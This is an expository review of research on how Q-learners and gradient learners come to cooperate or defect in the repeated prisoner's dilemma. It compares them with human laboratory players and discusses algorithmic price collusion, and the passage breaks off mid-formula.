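*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that learners that start out defecting can stop doing so if their starting estimates are high enough, or "optimistic" in computer science terms. This holds even though always defect is a resting point at every discount factor. The proof concerns self-play in the strict sense, where both players act on one shared table of estimates.

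In the running game with δ = 0.6, the theorem requires the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection to start between 2.5 and 4.375, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation to start between 4.375 and 7.5. The second estimate must also start higher than the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. In every state, the estimate for defecting must start higher than the estimate for cooperating, so that the players begin by always defecting. The state before the first round counts as mutual defection.

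The starting values in the next table meet these conditions. The other rows come from applying the update with α = 0.1 and no exploration.

| | After DD: cooperate | After DD: defect | After CC: cooperate | After CC: defect | What both players do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Defect every round |
| After round 13 | 4 | 3.97 | 6 | 7 | Alternate between CC and DD |
| After round 21 | 5.00 | 3.97 | 6 | 5.91 | Cooperate every round |
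| In the long run | 5.16 | 3.97 | 7.5 | 5.91 | Cooperate every round |

While both players defect, each gets 1 point per round and they stay in state DD. The estimate for defecting there falls from 5 toward 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, its true value when nobody cooperates. After 13 rounds it drops below the estimate for cooperating, which is still 4, and both players switch to cooperating. If the estimate for cooperating had started below 2.5, the estimate for defecting would never have fallen that far, and the players would have defected forever.

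They now cooperate after mutual defection and defect otherwise, a strategy that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. Both cooperate after DD and get 3, then both defect after CC and get 1, and so on. The estimate for defecting after CC starts at 7 and falls, because each such defection leads back to DD. If the alternation continued indefinitely, this estimate would settle at (1 + 0.6 × 3)/(1 − 0.36) = 4.375. In round 21 it falls below 6, the estimate for cooperating after CC, which the learners have not yet tried. If the estimate for cooperating after CC had started below 4.375, the learners would have kept alternating.

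From round 22 on, both players cooperate after CC or DD and defect after unequal moves, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. The estimate for cooperating after CC rises from 6 toward 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. The theorem requires this estimate to start below 7.5 so that it rises at this stage, because a falling estimate could drop back below the estimate for defecting.

The learners abandon each kind of defection because it earns less than they estimated, and try the alternative because their estimate of its value is too high. They do not reason about reciprocity at any point. The number of rounds they need is roughly proportional to 1/α, so the same sequence would take about ten times as long at a learning rate of 0.01.

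### What the proof depends on

Because the players share a table, they both switch to cooperating in the same round. With separate tables, one player's estimate for defecting after DD might fall to 3.97, below its estimate of 4 for cooperating, slightly before the other's did. That player would cooperate alone and get 0. If its best estimate after CD were 5, the round would be worth only 0.6 × 5 = 3. Its estimate for cooperating after DD would then fall to 3.9, and it would go back to defecting. Its partner would have earned 4 by defecting and become less inclined to switch. Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the main limitation of their analysis.

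A random exploratory move can disturb the sequence, so the proof keeps the learning rate α small. One round changes an estimate by at most α(T − S)/(1 − δ), which is 10α in the running game, so a few random moves don't change the order of the estimates. With a small enough α and ε, the players reach a cooperative strategy with high probability. "Cooperative" here includes lose-shift, under which two players cooperate only every second round. The theorem concerns how long the players take to reach such a strategy, and doesn't guarantee that they will stay with it if they keep exploring.

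The paper's simulations use payoffs that favor cooperation more than the running game's 4, 3, 1, 0. Defecting against a cooperator earns a player only 0.2 more than cooperating, and mutual cooperation gives each player 1.6 more than mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore an equilibrium at any discount factor above 1/8, compared with 1/2 in the running game, and δ = 0.6 is well above that threshold. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε. Cooperation was most likely when α and ε were both small, and no run reached it when the players made the lower-rated move a fifth of the time.

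They also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network computes the estimates. Because starting values can't be written directly into a network, the researchers first trained it for 500 steps against a partner that moved at random. In the running game, this training would teach a learner that defecting is worth 6.25 and cooperating 5.25 in every state. Both figures are far higher than the true values under mutual defection, because a random partner cooperates half the time. They lie outside the theorem's ranges, but applying the update to them in the shared table produces the same three steps.

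After this practice, the network played against itself while its exploration gradually declined. It moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, but by a different route from the one in the proof. It began cooperating after CD, then after DD and CC, and learned to defect after CD only around step 6,000. The final strategy therefore seems less sensitive to the details than the route to it, at least when the dilemma is mild and the players share a network.

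Q-learners can learn to cooperate without a shared table or optimistic starting values. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave each player its own table, with all estimates initially close to zero. When the learning rate was low and the discount factor high, both players came to act much like win-stay, lose-shift players and cooperated at a high rate. Otherwise, they began to tolerate each other's defections, and then the strategy of always defecting took over. This fits the way unconditional cooperators make it easier for defectors to spread in evolving populations.

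*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) maps when Q-learners cooperate and when they defect. With a gain of 0.2 from defecting and 1 from mutual cooperation, the map has a region of high cooperation, a region of full defection, and a third where short-sighted players with low learning rates still cooperate at a moderate level. If players are short-sighted enough, the threat of future losses can't explain their cooperation. Near some of the borders between regions, one player also earned noticeably more than the other, a difference that can't be seen when both players share a single table.

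### Learners that never stop exploring

A program that sets prices in a real market has to keep exploring, because demand and competitors change. Its estimates then keep fluctuating, and eventually a run of unusual results will reverse the order of two of them and change its strategy. Because no pair of such learners settles permanently on its strategies, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, measured cooperation as the share of time that two learners spend in cooperative strategies. Each learner has its own table, and α and ε are constant.

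If the learning rate is small enough, the learners provably keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to some strategy, not necessarily the other one in the pair. Because both players explore, any finite sequence of moves has some chance of occurring. By luck, a partner may behave for a long stretch as if it were following any given strategy, and the learner will then learn the best reply to it. The learners therefore do not get stuck permanently in either cooperation or defection.

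The proof gives an explicit upper limit on the learning rate. This limit is below 0.0004 at every discount factor in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, but their main simulations use learning rates between 0.1 and 0.2, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. The theorem also doesn't establish that the shares of time settle to fixed values independent of the starting point. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that they do, and their simulations support this.

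To predict which strategy will take up more of the time, they compared how easily random fluctuations can dislodge each one. A strategy is most vulnerable in the state where its two estimates are closest together. In the table of resting points, the smallest gap is 0.2 for win-stay, lose-shift and 1 for always defect, so at δ = 0.6 much smaller fluctuations would be enough to end cooperation. Without exploration, the smallest gap for win-stay, lose-shift exceeds that for always defect when

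δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, and exploration only raises it, so the rule predicts that defection will dominate in the running game at every discount factor. In a donation game the condition becomes δ > 2c/(b − c), which is twice the threshold at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium. Cooperation can dominate only if the benefit is more than three times the cost, and in the running game the benefit is exactly three times the cost. If it were five times the cost, the boundary for δ would be 0.5 without exploration and about 0.63 with ε = 0.1.

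This boundary is a rule of thumb that ignores differences in the size of the fluctuations. It also doesn't explain why, at δ = 0.6, grim trigger was almost absent from the simulations across the whole range of payoffs, even though it has the same smallest gap as always defect in the running game.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, each from ten different starting points and for 200 million rounds. They scored its predictions with a measure called macro F1. It takes into account how often each kind of prediction was right and how many of the actual cases it caught, and gives cooperation and defection equal weight. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. They report scores of 0.85 to 0.95, but the score depends heavily on what counts as cooperation:

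| What counts as a cooperative outcome | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategies take up most of the time spent in the five strategies tracked | about 0.9 |
| Mutual defection occurs in less than half of all rounds | about 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation exceeds half the rate expected from two win-stay, lose-shift players | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Mutual cooperation occurs in at least half of all rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |

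The five strategies are the three resting points, always cooperate and lose-shift. Always cooperate and lose-shift count as cooperative, as does win-stay, lose-shift. Near the boundary, the players make different moves much of the time, and each exploits the other about equally often. The boundary is therefore a good predictor of when learners will escape constant defection, but a much weaker predictor of when they will cooperate most of the time. Meylahn and Schäfer interpret the boundary the same way.

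Its accuracy also falls when α and ε are small, because the starting values still affect the learners after 200 million rounds. With both set to 0.025, the score for the strategy-based measure drops to 0.82. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem requires small values of α and ε, so the two papers apply to different circumstances. When learning and exploration rates are low, the starting values can determine the outcome for longer than most relationships last, but the payoffs and the discount factor matter more as those rates rise.

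### Noise, and learners without memory

Random fluctuations can help cooperation as well as destroy it. Two learners that start near the always-defect strategy will stay there if their estimates follow their average course exactly. If the estimates fluctuate, the learners may happen to reach win-stay, lose-shift and remain there for a long time. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found that fluctuations promote cooperation among learners that update their estimates after a batch of rounds rather than after every round. According to Bertrand and colleagues, these learners keep changing strategies but mostly play win-stay, lose-shift, even without a shared table. In earlier work by Galla (2011), learners chose among always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, and noise made them cycle between cooperation and defection.

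More exploration can sometimes help cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' moves also improve or damage their environment. In this game, a moderate amount of exploration eliminated the defecting outcome, although the learners were a different kind that gradually adjusts the probabilities of its moves.

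A Q-learner can cooperate even if it has no memory of the previous round. Such a learner has only two estimates, one for each move. Its move doesn't affect its situation in the next round, so defecting is always worth exactly one point more than cooperating, and the estimates can't settle with cooperation's higher. But Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that for some payoffs and exploration rates there is another equilibrium, in which the two estimates are equal and the learners cooperate part of the time.

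This happens because a learner updates the estimate for its usual move much more often than the estimate for its other move. Suppose again that δ = 0.6 and α = 0.1, and that two learners' estimates move together, at 7.5 for cooperating and 7.4 for defecting, so both cooperate. A random defection against a cooperator is worth 4 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 8.5, which raises the estimate for defecting to 7.51, and both switch to defection. The next round is worth only about 5.5 to each, so the estimate drops to 7.31, and they cooperate until further random defections push it above 7.5 again. Neither player is punishing the other. Each would do better by always defecting, but whenever both defect, the estimate for defecting soon falls below the estimate for cooperating.

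*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) analyses a class of learners that includes memoryless Q-learners, in the limit where they stop experimenting after exploring their options sufficiently. Whether they end up cooperating or defecting depends on a formula that relates the learning rate to the payoffs, whereas the equilibrium analysis of repeated games does not involve the learning rate. This cooperation results from the learning process, and a partner that could recognize it could exploit it without risking retaliation.

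### Is the cooperation an artefact?

Many simulations of pricing programs gradually reduce exploration to zero, so the learners eventually settle on fixed strategies. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that this reduction is a major cause of the cooperation. In their view, what looks like a system of rewards and punishments may be left over from the learning process. A learner that has stopped exploring can't find out that defecting would be more profitable.

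The three-step sequence shows how this could happen. If the discount factor is lowered to 0.4, win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose the learners don't explore, and their shared table starts with estimates for cooperating and defecting of 2.2 and 3 after DD, and 4 and 4.5 after CC. They go through the same steps as before and end up cooperating in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.4) = 5. A single defection against a win-stay, lose-shift partner would be worth 4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.16 × 5 = 5.2. The learners never discover this because their estimate for defecting after CC is stuck at just under 4, so they never defect after CC again. With continued exploration, they would eventually correct the estimate and cooperation would break down.

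Meylahn and Schäfer designed their study to answer this objection. Their learners never stop exploring, so they keep testing whether defection earns more, and in many games they still spend most of their time in cooperative strategies. Fading exploration can't be the only explanation for cooperation in those games. But with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary predicts that learners who keep exploring will mostly defect, so the objection still applies if Q-learners with fading exploration cooperate in that game.

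Meylahn and Schäfer also accept that cooperation between algorithms is not yet collusion between firms, because the firms would need a reason to adopt those algorithms. Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began using machine-learning tools to set prices after 2017. As Bertrand and colleagues report, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted the tools. One would expect this if the programs had learned to cooperate, but higher margins alone can't show whether the threat of retaliation was deterring price cuts or the programs had just stopped trying price cuts.

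## Q-learners and people compared in the same games

Q-learners cooperate in some repeated dilemmas and defect in others, but their cooperation rates mean little without a comparison. One comparison is with people, whom economists have for decades paid to play the same game in laboratories.

### What experienced players do

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled the results of 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. When a game ended, everyone started a new one, usually with a new partner.

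From these data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5. Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the running game and halving the result gives these payoffs.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Players hardly react to the chance of another round at first, but they react strongly once they have experience. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation dwindles with experience when it can't be an equilibrium. Even when it can be, many experienced players don't cooperate. In the running game at δ = 0.5, grim trigger is an equilibrium, but only half of them cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that most people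 cooperate only when doing so is worthwhile even if they are quite unsure that their partner will cooperate.

### The basin of attraction of always defect

Economists measure how much doubt cooperation can withstand by reducing the game to a choice between grim trigger and always defect. Suppose a player believes that the partner uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Against a grim-trigger partner, grim trigger earns (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) more than always defect. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger loses one point, in the first round. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good when

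p(3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p, which simplifies to p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

The right-hand side is the size of the "basin of attraction of always defect", the range of beliefs for which a player does better by defecting. At δ = 1/3 it is 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the player is certain that the partner will reciprocate. It falls to 1/2 at δ = 0.5 and to 1/18 at δ = 0.9, where cooperating is worthwhile even if only one partner in 18 reciprocates.

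Across the pooled experiments, people cooperated less in games with a larger basin. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that basin size also accounts for an important part of the differences in early cooperation between games of known length, where backward induction predicts no cooperation. But a small basin doesn't guarantee cooperation. In some of the pooled games with a basin of only about 0.2, fewer than half of the players cooperated.

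### Twelve games

In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026), Kasberger, Martin and colleagues ran Q-learners in games that people also played. A player got 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which made twelve games. The running game is slightly more favorable to cooperation than the version with R = 40. Earlier experiments supplied human data for eight of the games. For the other four, with R of 40 or 48 and δ of 0.9 or 0.95, the team recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, who played up to 15 repeated games each.

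For each game they also trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners. Each learner had its own table, a memory of one round and a learning rate of 0.15, and its exploration fell from almost constant to none. Training ended when neither learner's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or when the pair had played a billion rounds. The pair then played 1,000 more rounds without learning or exploring, and only these rounds counted. In the main setting, each learner tried each entry in its table about 20 times on average through random exploration, and in another setting about 1,000 times. The next table lists the games from the smallest basin to the largest.

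| R | δ | Basin | People cooperate | Q-learners, 20 tries | Q-learners, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.029 | 88% | 60% | 91% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 0.060 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.094 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.102 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.163 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.224 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.271 | 60% | 0.35% | 0% |
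| 48 | 0.5 | 0.383 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.722 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.813 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

In the main setting, people cooperated more than Q-learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms almost never did. According to the paper's text, the algorithms' cooperation rate never exceeds 60 per cent, but the appendix lists 66 per cent for R = 48 and δ = 0.9.

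With R = 40 and δ = 0.9, even a 41-point gap between Q-learners and people was not significant. That game had only six independent groups of people, and the Q-learners' results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 45 points around a mean of 39. Most pairs of Q-learners must have cooperated either nearly always or hardly ever. The significance test compares rankings, and many of the pairs that cooperated nearly always ranked above the people.

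The basin measure, which economists developed to explain human behavior, predicts which games produce more cooperation at least as well for Q-learners as for people. The Q-learners' cooperation in the main setting falls almost steadily down the table. People cooperated less in the games with R = 32 than the basin measure predicts, perhaps because mutual cooperation earns them only 7 points more than mutual defection.

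More exploration made the Q-learners cooperate more in the three most favorable games and less, or no more, in the others. At δ = 0.95, they overtook people by 2 points when R was 40 and by 4 points when R was 48. Both differences were significant.

This lead depends on comparing algorithms after training with people whose figures include the games in which they were still learning. In their last game at δ = 0.95, people cooperated 93 per cent of the time with either reward, compared with 85 and 91 per cent for the Q-learners. Q-learners that explored just as much but remembered two rounds cooperated about 97 and 100 per cent of the time, more than even experienced people.

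### Different ways of cooperating

Kasberger and colleagues could read a Q-learner's strategy from its table, but they had to infer people's strategies from their moves. Their method assumes that each person picks one strategy from a list of 25 and follows it in each round with the same high probability, making a mistake otherwise. Suppose that probability is 0.95, and that nine of a person's ten moves match tit-for-tat while four match always-defect. The probability of this record is about 3 per cent for a tit-for-tat player and about one in 80 million for an always-defect player. The method looks for the mix of strategies that makes everyone's records most likely.

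The method cannot distinguish some strategies, such as tit-for-tat and always cooperate, until somebody defects. To test it, the team forced Q-learners to make a few random moves and applied the method to their partners' responses. The estimated share of each strategy was close to the share read directly from the Q-tables.

In the four games with δ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their variants accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of the human strategies. The Q-learners used tit-for-tat less often and almost never used grim trigger. Many learned win-stay, lose-shift, which the method did not detect among people.

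In the games with R = 48 and δ of at least 0.9, most Q-learners learned to cooperate only after mutual defection, a strategy the paper calls win-shift, lose-shift. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they average 36.5 points a round instead of the 48 they would get from constant cooperation. When δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the strategy's share grew from 56 to 64 per cent, which helps explain why cooperation fell from 66 to 60 per cent even though future rounds mattered more.

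The cycle is not an equilibrium. A player who defected in the cooperative round would get 50 instead of 48, both would defect in the next round, and the cycle would then resume. Defecting therefore gains 2 points every second round without lowering later payoffs. A learner can miss this because it rarely visits the state that follows a defection against a cooperator, so its estimate there may date from a time when both players mostly defected. At δ = 0.95 the correct value in that state is about 724, and an estimate just 3 points too low is enough to keep the learner cooperating.

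This supports Abada and Lambin's argument that some of the cooperation is left over from training, but that can't explain all of it. When the team kept exploration at 5 per cent or more throughout training, win-shift, lose-shift became less common, while both win-stay, lose-shift and always cooperate became more common. In the most favorable game, cooperation rose to 92 per cent.

### New partners after each game

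People in the laboratory changed partners between games, whereas each Q-learner kept the same partner throughout. To test whether this mattered, Kasberger and colleagues first divided a pair's training into separate repeated games, each ending at random with probability 1 − δ, but kept the two learners together. The learners' cooperation rates and main strategies changed little.

Next they put the Q-learners in groups of ten and drew new pairs after each repeated game, as in their human experiments. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. This closer match to the human procedure widened the gap between Q-learners and people in the game with R = 48 and δ = 0.9. The Q-learners had cooperated 66 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but now did so less than 10 per cent of the time, while people cooperated 89 per cent of the time.

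Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared in the groups of ten, and when the Q-learners cooperated, they mostly used grim trigger. The change of partners may not be the only cause, because training also took longer when all ten learners had to settle on a strategy, and the team did not separate the two effects. Each learner also used a single table for all nine partners, so it could not adapt to any one of them. People came to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience with strangers, and in the four new games they already cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in their first repeated game.

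### Schaefer's frontier

The basin measure gives the tipping point between cooperation and defection but does not measure how strongly the payoffs push players away from it. Maximilian Schaefer's *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* accounts for both. It models a population in which grim trigger and always defect spread according to what they earn. The population's state is like a ball on a hill whose summit is the tipping point, with one side sloping down toward universal cooperation and the other toward universal defection. The basin is the width of the defection side, while Schaefer compares the heights of the two descents.

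If a fraction p of the population uses grim trigger, the slope of the hill is

p(1 − p)[b(1 − p) − ap],

where a is grim trigger's average gain per round against its own kind and b is its average loss against always defect. In the running game, on Schaefer's scale, a = δ − 1/3 and b = (1 − δ)/3. In simulations of Q-learners with constant learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1, cooperative strategies began to appear when

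(descent toward cooperation)/(descent toward defection) = K(α) × ε × δ/(1 − δ).

Schaefer fitted the factor K(α) to the simulations separately for each learning rate and does not claim to derive the formula from theory. The definition of "cooperative" requires players to resume cooperation after mutual defection, so it excludes grim trigger.

With α and ε both at 0.1, K(α) is about 1,430. In the running game with a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the ratio of the cooperative descent to the other descent is 206, well below the required 571. At δ = 0.9, the ratio is about 2,670, which exceeds the required 1,290. Q-learners should therefore start to cooperate at about δ = 0.86.

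Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary, by contrast, predicts that defection will dominate the running game at every discount factor. Schaefer's frontier better fits the runs in which Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at 5 per cent or more. Meylahn and Schäfer's rule also predicts defection at every discount factor when R = 40, yet the learners in those runs cooperated 74 per cent of the time at δ = 0.95. Schaefer's frontier classifies all twelve games correctly, even when calculated with the factor for α = 0.1 because Schaefer gives none for the actual learning rate of 0.15. Cooperation was 74, 84 and 92 per cent in the three games above the frontier and at most 16 per cent in the other nine. Very patient Q-learners may therefore cooperate in the running game even if they never stop exploring.

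Schaefer also compared the simulations with 24 of the games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. The correlation between people's cooperation rates and the Q-learners' share of cooperative strategies was above 0.8. The same conditions favor cooperation in both groups, although people reach much higher levels in many games. In the one game where the frontier and the basin measure made opposite predictions, fewer than half of the people cooperated, as the frontier predicted, but one game isn't enough to show which measure better predicts people's behavior.

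### When cooperation harms buyers

A low rate of cooperation between sellers' algorithms can be good for customers. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are two sellers' profits, and cooperating means charging a high price. If customers buy the same amount at either price, mutual cooperation raises the sellers' combined profit from 2 to 6, and customers pay the extra 4.

Kasberger and colleagues based their Q-learners on those of Calvano and colleagues (2020), who simulated sellers choosing among many prices. The simulated sellers often settled on prices above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually recovered, as they would if the other seller punished the cut and then forgave it. Klein (2021) found the same pattern.

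Later work shows that the outcome depends heavily on how the algorithm learns. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) compared two types of Q-learner in a market where sellers offer identical goods. The first type updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, and its prices stayed above the competitive level. The second also calculated what the other prices would have earned, and its prices soon fell to the competitive level. In the running game, the second type would calculate after every round that defecting earns one point more than cooperating, so its estimate for defecting could not become outdated in the way that lets memoryless learners cooperate.

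Algorithms can collude more than people do. Werner (2022) found this in laboratory markets where people set prices against either other people or algorithms that had already learned to price. This result need not contradict those from the twelve games, where people's lead in cooperation also disappeared under some settings. Kasberger and colleagues warn that a game with two moves may miss much of what happens when sellers can choose among many prices. Their results with fixed partners are also more relevant to sellers who face the same rival every day than are the much lower cooperation rates among strangers.

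## Learners that follow the gradient of their own payoff

At each step, a gradient learner calculates how fast its payoff would change if it raised each of its probabilities of cooperating. These rates make up the gradient. The learner then adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, and the learning rate determines how large the adjustment is. Unlike a Q-learner, it keeps no table of estimates. It is selfish because it counts only its own payoff, and short-sighted because it treats the other player's strategy as fixed even though the other player is learning too.

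Much of the theory concerns reactive strategies, which cooperate with probability p after the other player cooperated and with probability q after the other player defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, always defect has p = q = 0, and generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q above 0, so it sometimes forgives a defection. The difference r = p − q measures reciprocity, or how much a player's behavior depends on what the other player did.

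### When cooperating more pays

Suppose a learner plays the running game for a very long time, without discounting, against an opponent with a fixed reactive strategy. If the learner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the opponent cooperates in a fraction

y = px + q(1 − x) = q + rx.

The learner's average payoff is 1 + 3y − x, which now becomes

1 + 3q + (3r − 1)x.

Cooperating more therefore raises a learner's payoff exactly when the opponent's reciprocity, r, is above 1/3. In a donation game with cost c and benefit b, the threshold is c/b, because each extra act of cooperation costs c and brings back br. Wolfe and Plotkin base their analysis of gradient learners on this rule. The table applies it to two equally forgiving opponents.

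| Opponent | Reciprocity | Payoff from always defecting | Payoff from always cooperating | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, q = 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

The opponent's overall rate of cooperation does not affect the sign of the gradient. An opponent that always cooperates has a reciprocity of zero, so a gradient learner learns to defect against it.

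The rule gives the direction of learning, and the full gradient also gives its speed. Let r₁ be the learner's own reciprocity and r₂ the opponent's. Rearranged, Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas are:

- payoff change from raising the learner's p: (br₂ − c) × y/(1 − r₁r₂)
- payoff change from raising the learner's q: (br₂ − c) × (1 − y)/(1 − r₁r₂)

Both components of the gradient have the same sign, so the learner raises both probabilities or lowers both. But p matters only after the opponent cooperates, and q only after it defects. Against an opponent that nearly always defects, y is close to zero, so the learner's forgiveness, q, falls quickly while p hardly changes. The divisor 1 − r₁r₂ makes the gradient larger when both players are strong reciprocators, because a change in one player's behavior changes the other's, which in turn changes the first's.

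### Why pairs slide into defection

If p and q start as random numbers between 0 and 1, a player's reciprocity exceeds 1/3 with probability 2/9. Both players start below this threshold in about 60 per cent of random pairs, so both begin by cooperating less. Both start above it in only 5 per cent.

The next table shows where three pairs in the running game end up if both players follow the gradient in very small steps at the same learning rate. The strong reciprocator starts with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, and the weak one with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3.

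| Pair | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong reciprocators | 75% | 100% |
| Two weak reciprocators | 38% | 14% |
| One of each | 55% and 41% | 0% |

The two weak reciprocators stop at 14 per cent because q falls faster than p, which raises their reciprocity to exactly 1/3, where the gradient is zero. Any small difference between the players would upset this balance.

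In the mixed pair, the weak reciprocator gains by cooperating more, so it raises both probabilities. Its p soon reaches 1, but its forgiveness keeps rising. Its reciprocity therefore falls, and the strong reciprocator then gains by defecting more. At one point the strong reciprocator cooperates in less than a quarter of rounds while its partner still cooperates in more than three quarters. The partner responds by forgiving less and then exploits the strong reciprocator in turn, after which both defect in every round.

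Simulations with a wider range of strategies also mostly end in defection. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) paired selfish learners with memory-one strategies in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The learners tried small random changes and kept those that raised their own payoff, rather than calculating gradients. About 6 per cent of 100,000 pairs reached mutual cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 isolated pairs of gradient learners with a little random noise in each step. Cooperation fell below 5 per cent in 98.9 per cent of the pairs, and the rest stayed close to full cooperation.

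### A population in which everyone plays everyone

Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated a population of 2,500 gradient learners, with c/b = 1/2. In each step, every learner plays a long repeated game with every other learner and calculates the gradient of its average payoff across these games. All the learners then update their strategies at the same time. Each learner's p and q start at random values and must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, as if learners made occasional mistakes.

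When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When Wolfe and Plotkin drew the rates at random between 0.01 and 0.39, which leaves the average at 0.2, the population approached generous tit-for-tat with q close to 1/2. With b = 1, two such players get about 0.499 each per round, compared with almost nothing for two defectors. In both cases the learners were equally selfish and updated their strategies deterministically.

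The average opponent in the starting population has zero reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin calculated that following the gradient against this population lowers both p and q for every strategy, including tit-for-tat. Fast learners' p and q quickly fall toward zero, and soon most of the population is defecting.

Slow learners have barely moved by then. Facing the same gradient, a learner with a rate of 0.01 takes steps one twentieth as long as one with a rate of 0.2. By the time it has moved far, its opponents mostly defect, so it loses its forgiveness, q, but keeps most of its p. Against a population of only defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that starts with a high p can therefore be close to tit-for-tat when it reaches minimum forgiveness. When everyone learns at the same speed, all learners move during the early period, when p falls as well.

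Reciprocity decides the outcome, and once every learner has reached the minimum q, a learner's reciprocity depends almost entirely on p. At this point, the equal-rate population has a higher average p than the mixed-rate population, but a lower maximum. The mixed-rate population contains more complete defectors and more extreme reciprocators, and the reciprocators matter more because of the divisor in the gradient.

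To check that this distribution determined the outcome, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates when forgiveness reached its minimum. The mixed-rate population still reached generous tit-for-tat when all its members switched to the same sufficiently low rate. The equal-rate population still ended at always defect when its members switched to different rates. Differences in learning rate therefore matter early on, when they preserve reciprocity, but are not needed for the later rise in cooperation.

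Generosity returns first among the strongest reciprocators. In a mix of always-defect players and reciprocators with p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, where c/b = 1/2, a reciprocator gains by raising q once reciprocators make up about 32 per cent of the population. A defector gains by raising its own q only once reciprocators make up about 57 per cent. In the simulation, the learners near tit-for-tat started to forgive at around step 4,600, while others were still defecting. By step 5,800, every learner had the maximum p, and the average q was 0.41.

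Forgiveness then rose slowly toward 1/2, the limit for generous tit-for-tat at this cost. As the average approached the limit, some of the most forgiving learners began to exploit the others by lowering their p. The others became slightly less forgiving, and most of the exploiters returned to full reciprocity. One of the 2,500 learners still had not returned when the simulation ended at step 25,000. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a smaller sample of the population for another ten billion updates, with every learning rate multiplied by 100, and the sample kept moving closer to generous tit-for-tat.

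### What the theorems cover

No theorem establishes that different learning rates lead a random population to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin's main theorem concerns a population that has already reached minimum forgiveness. For each player with reciprocity s, calculate

(bs − c)(s + 1)

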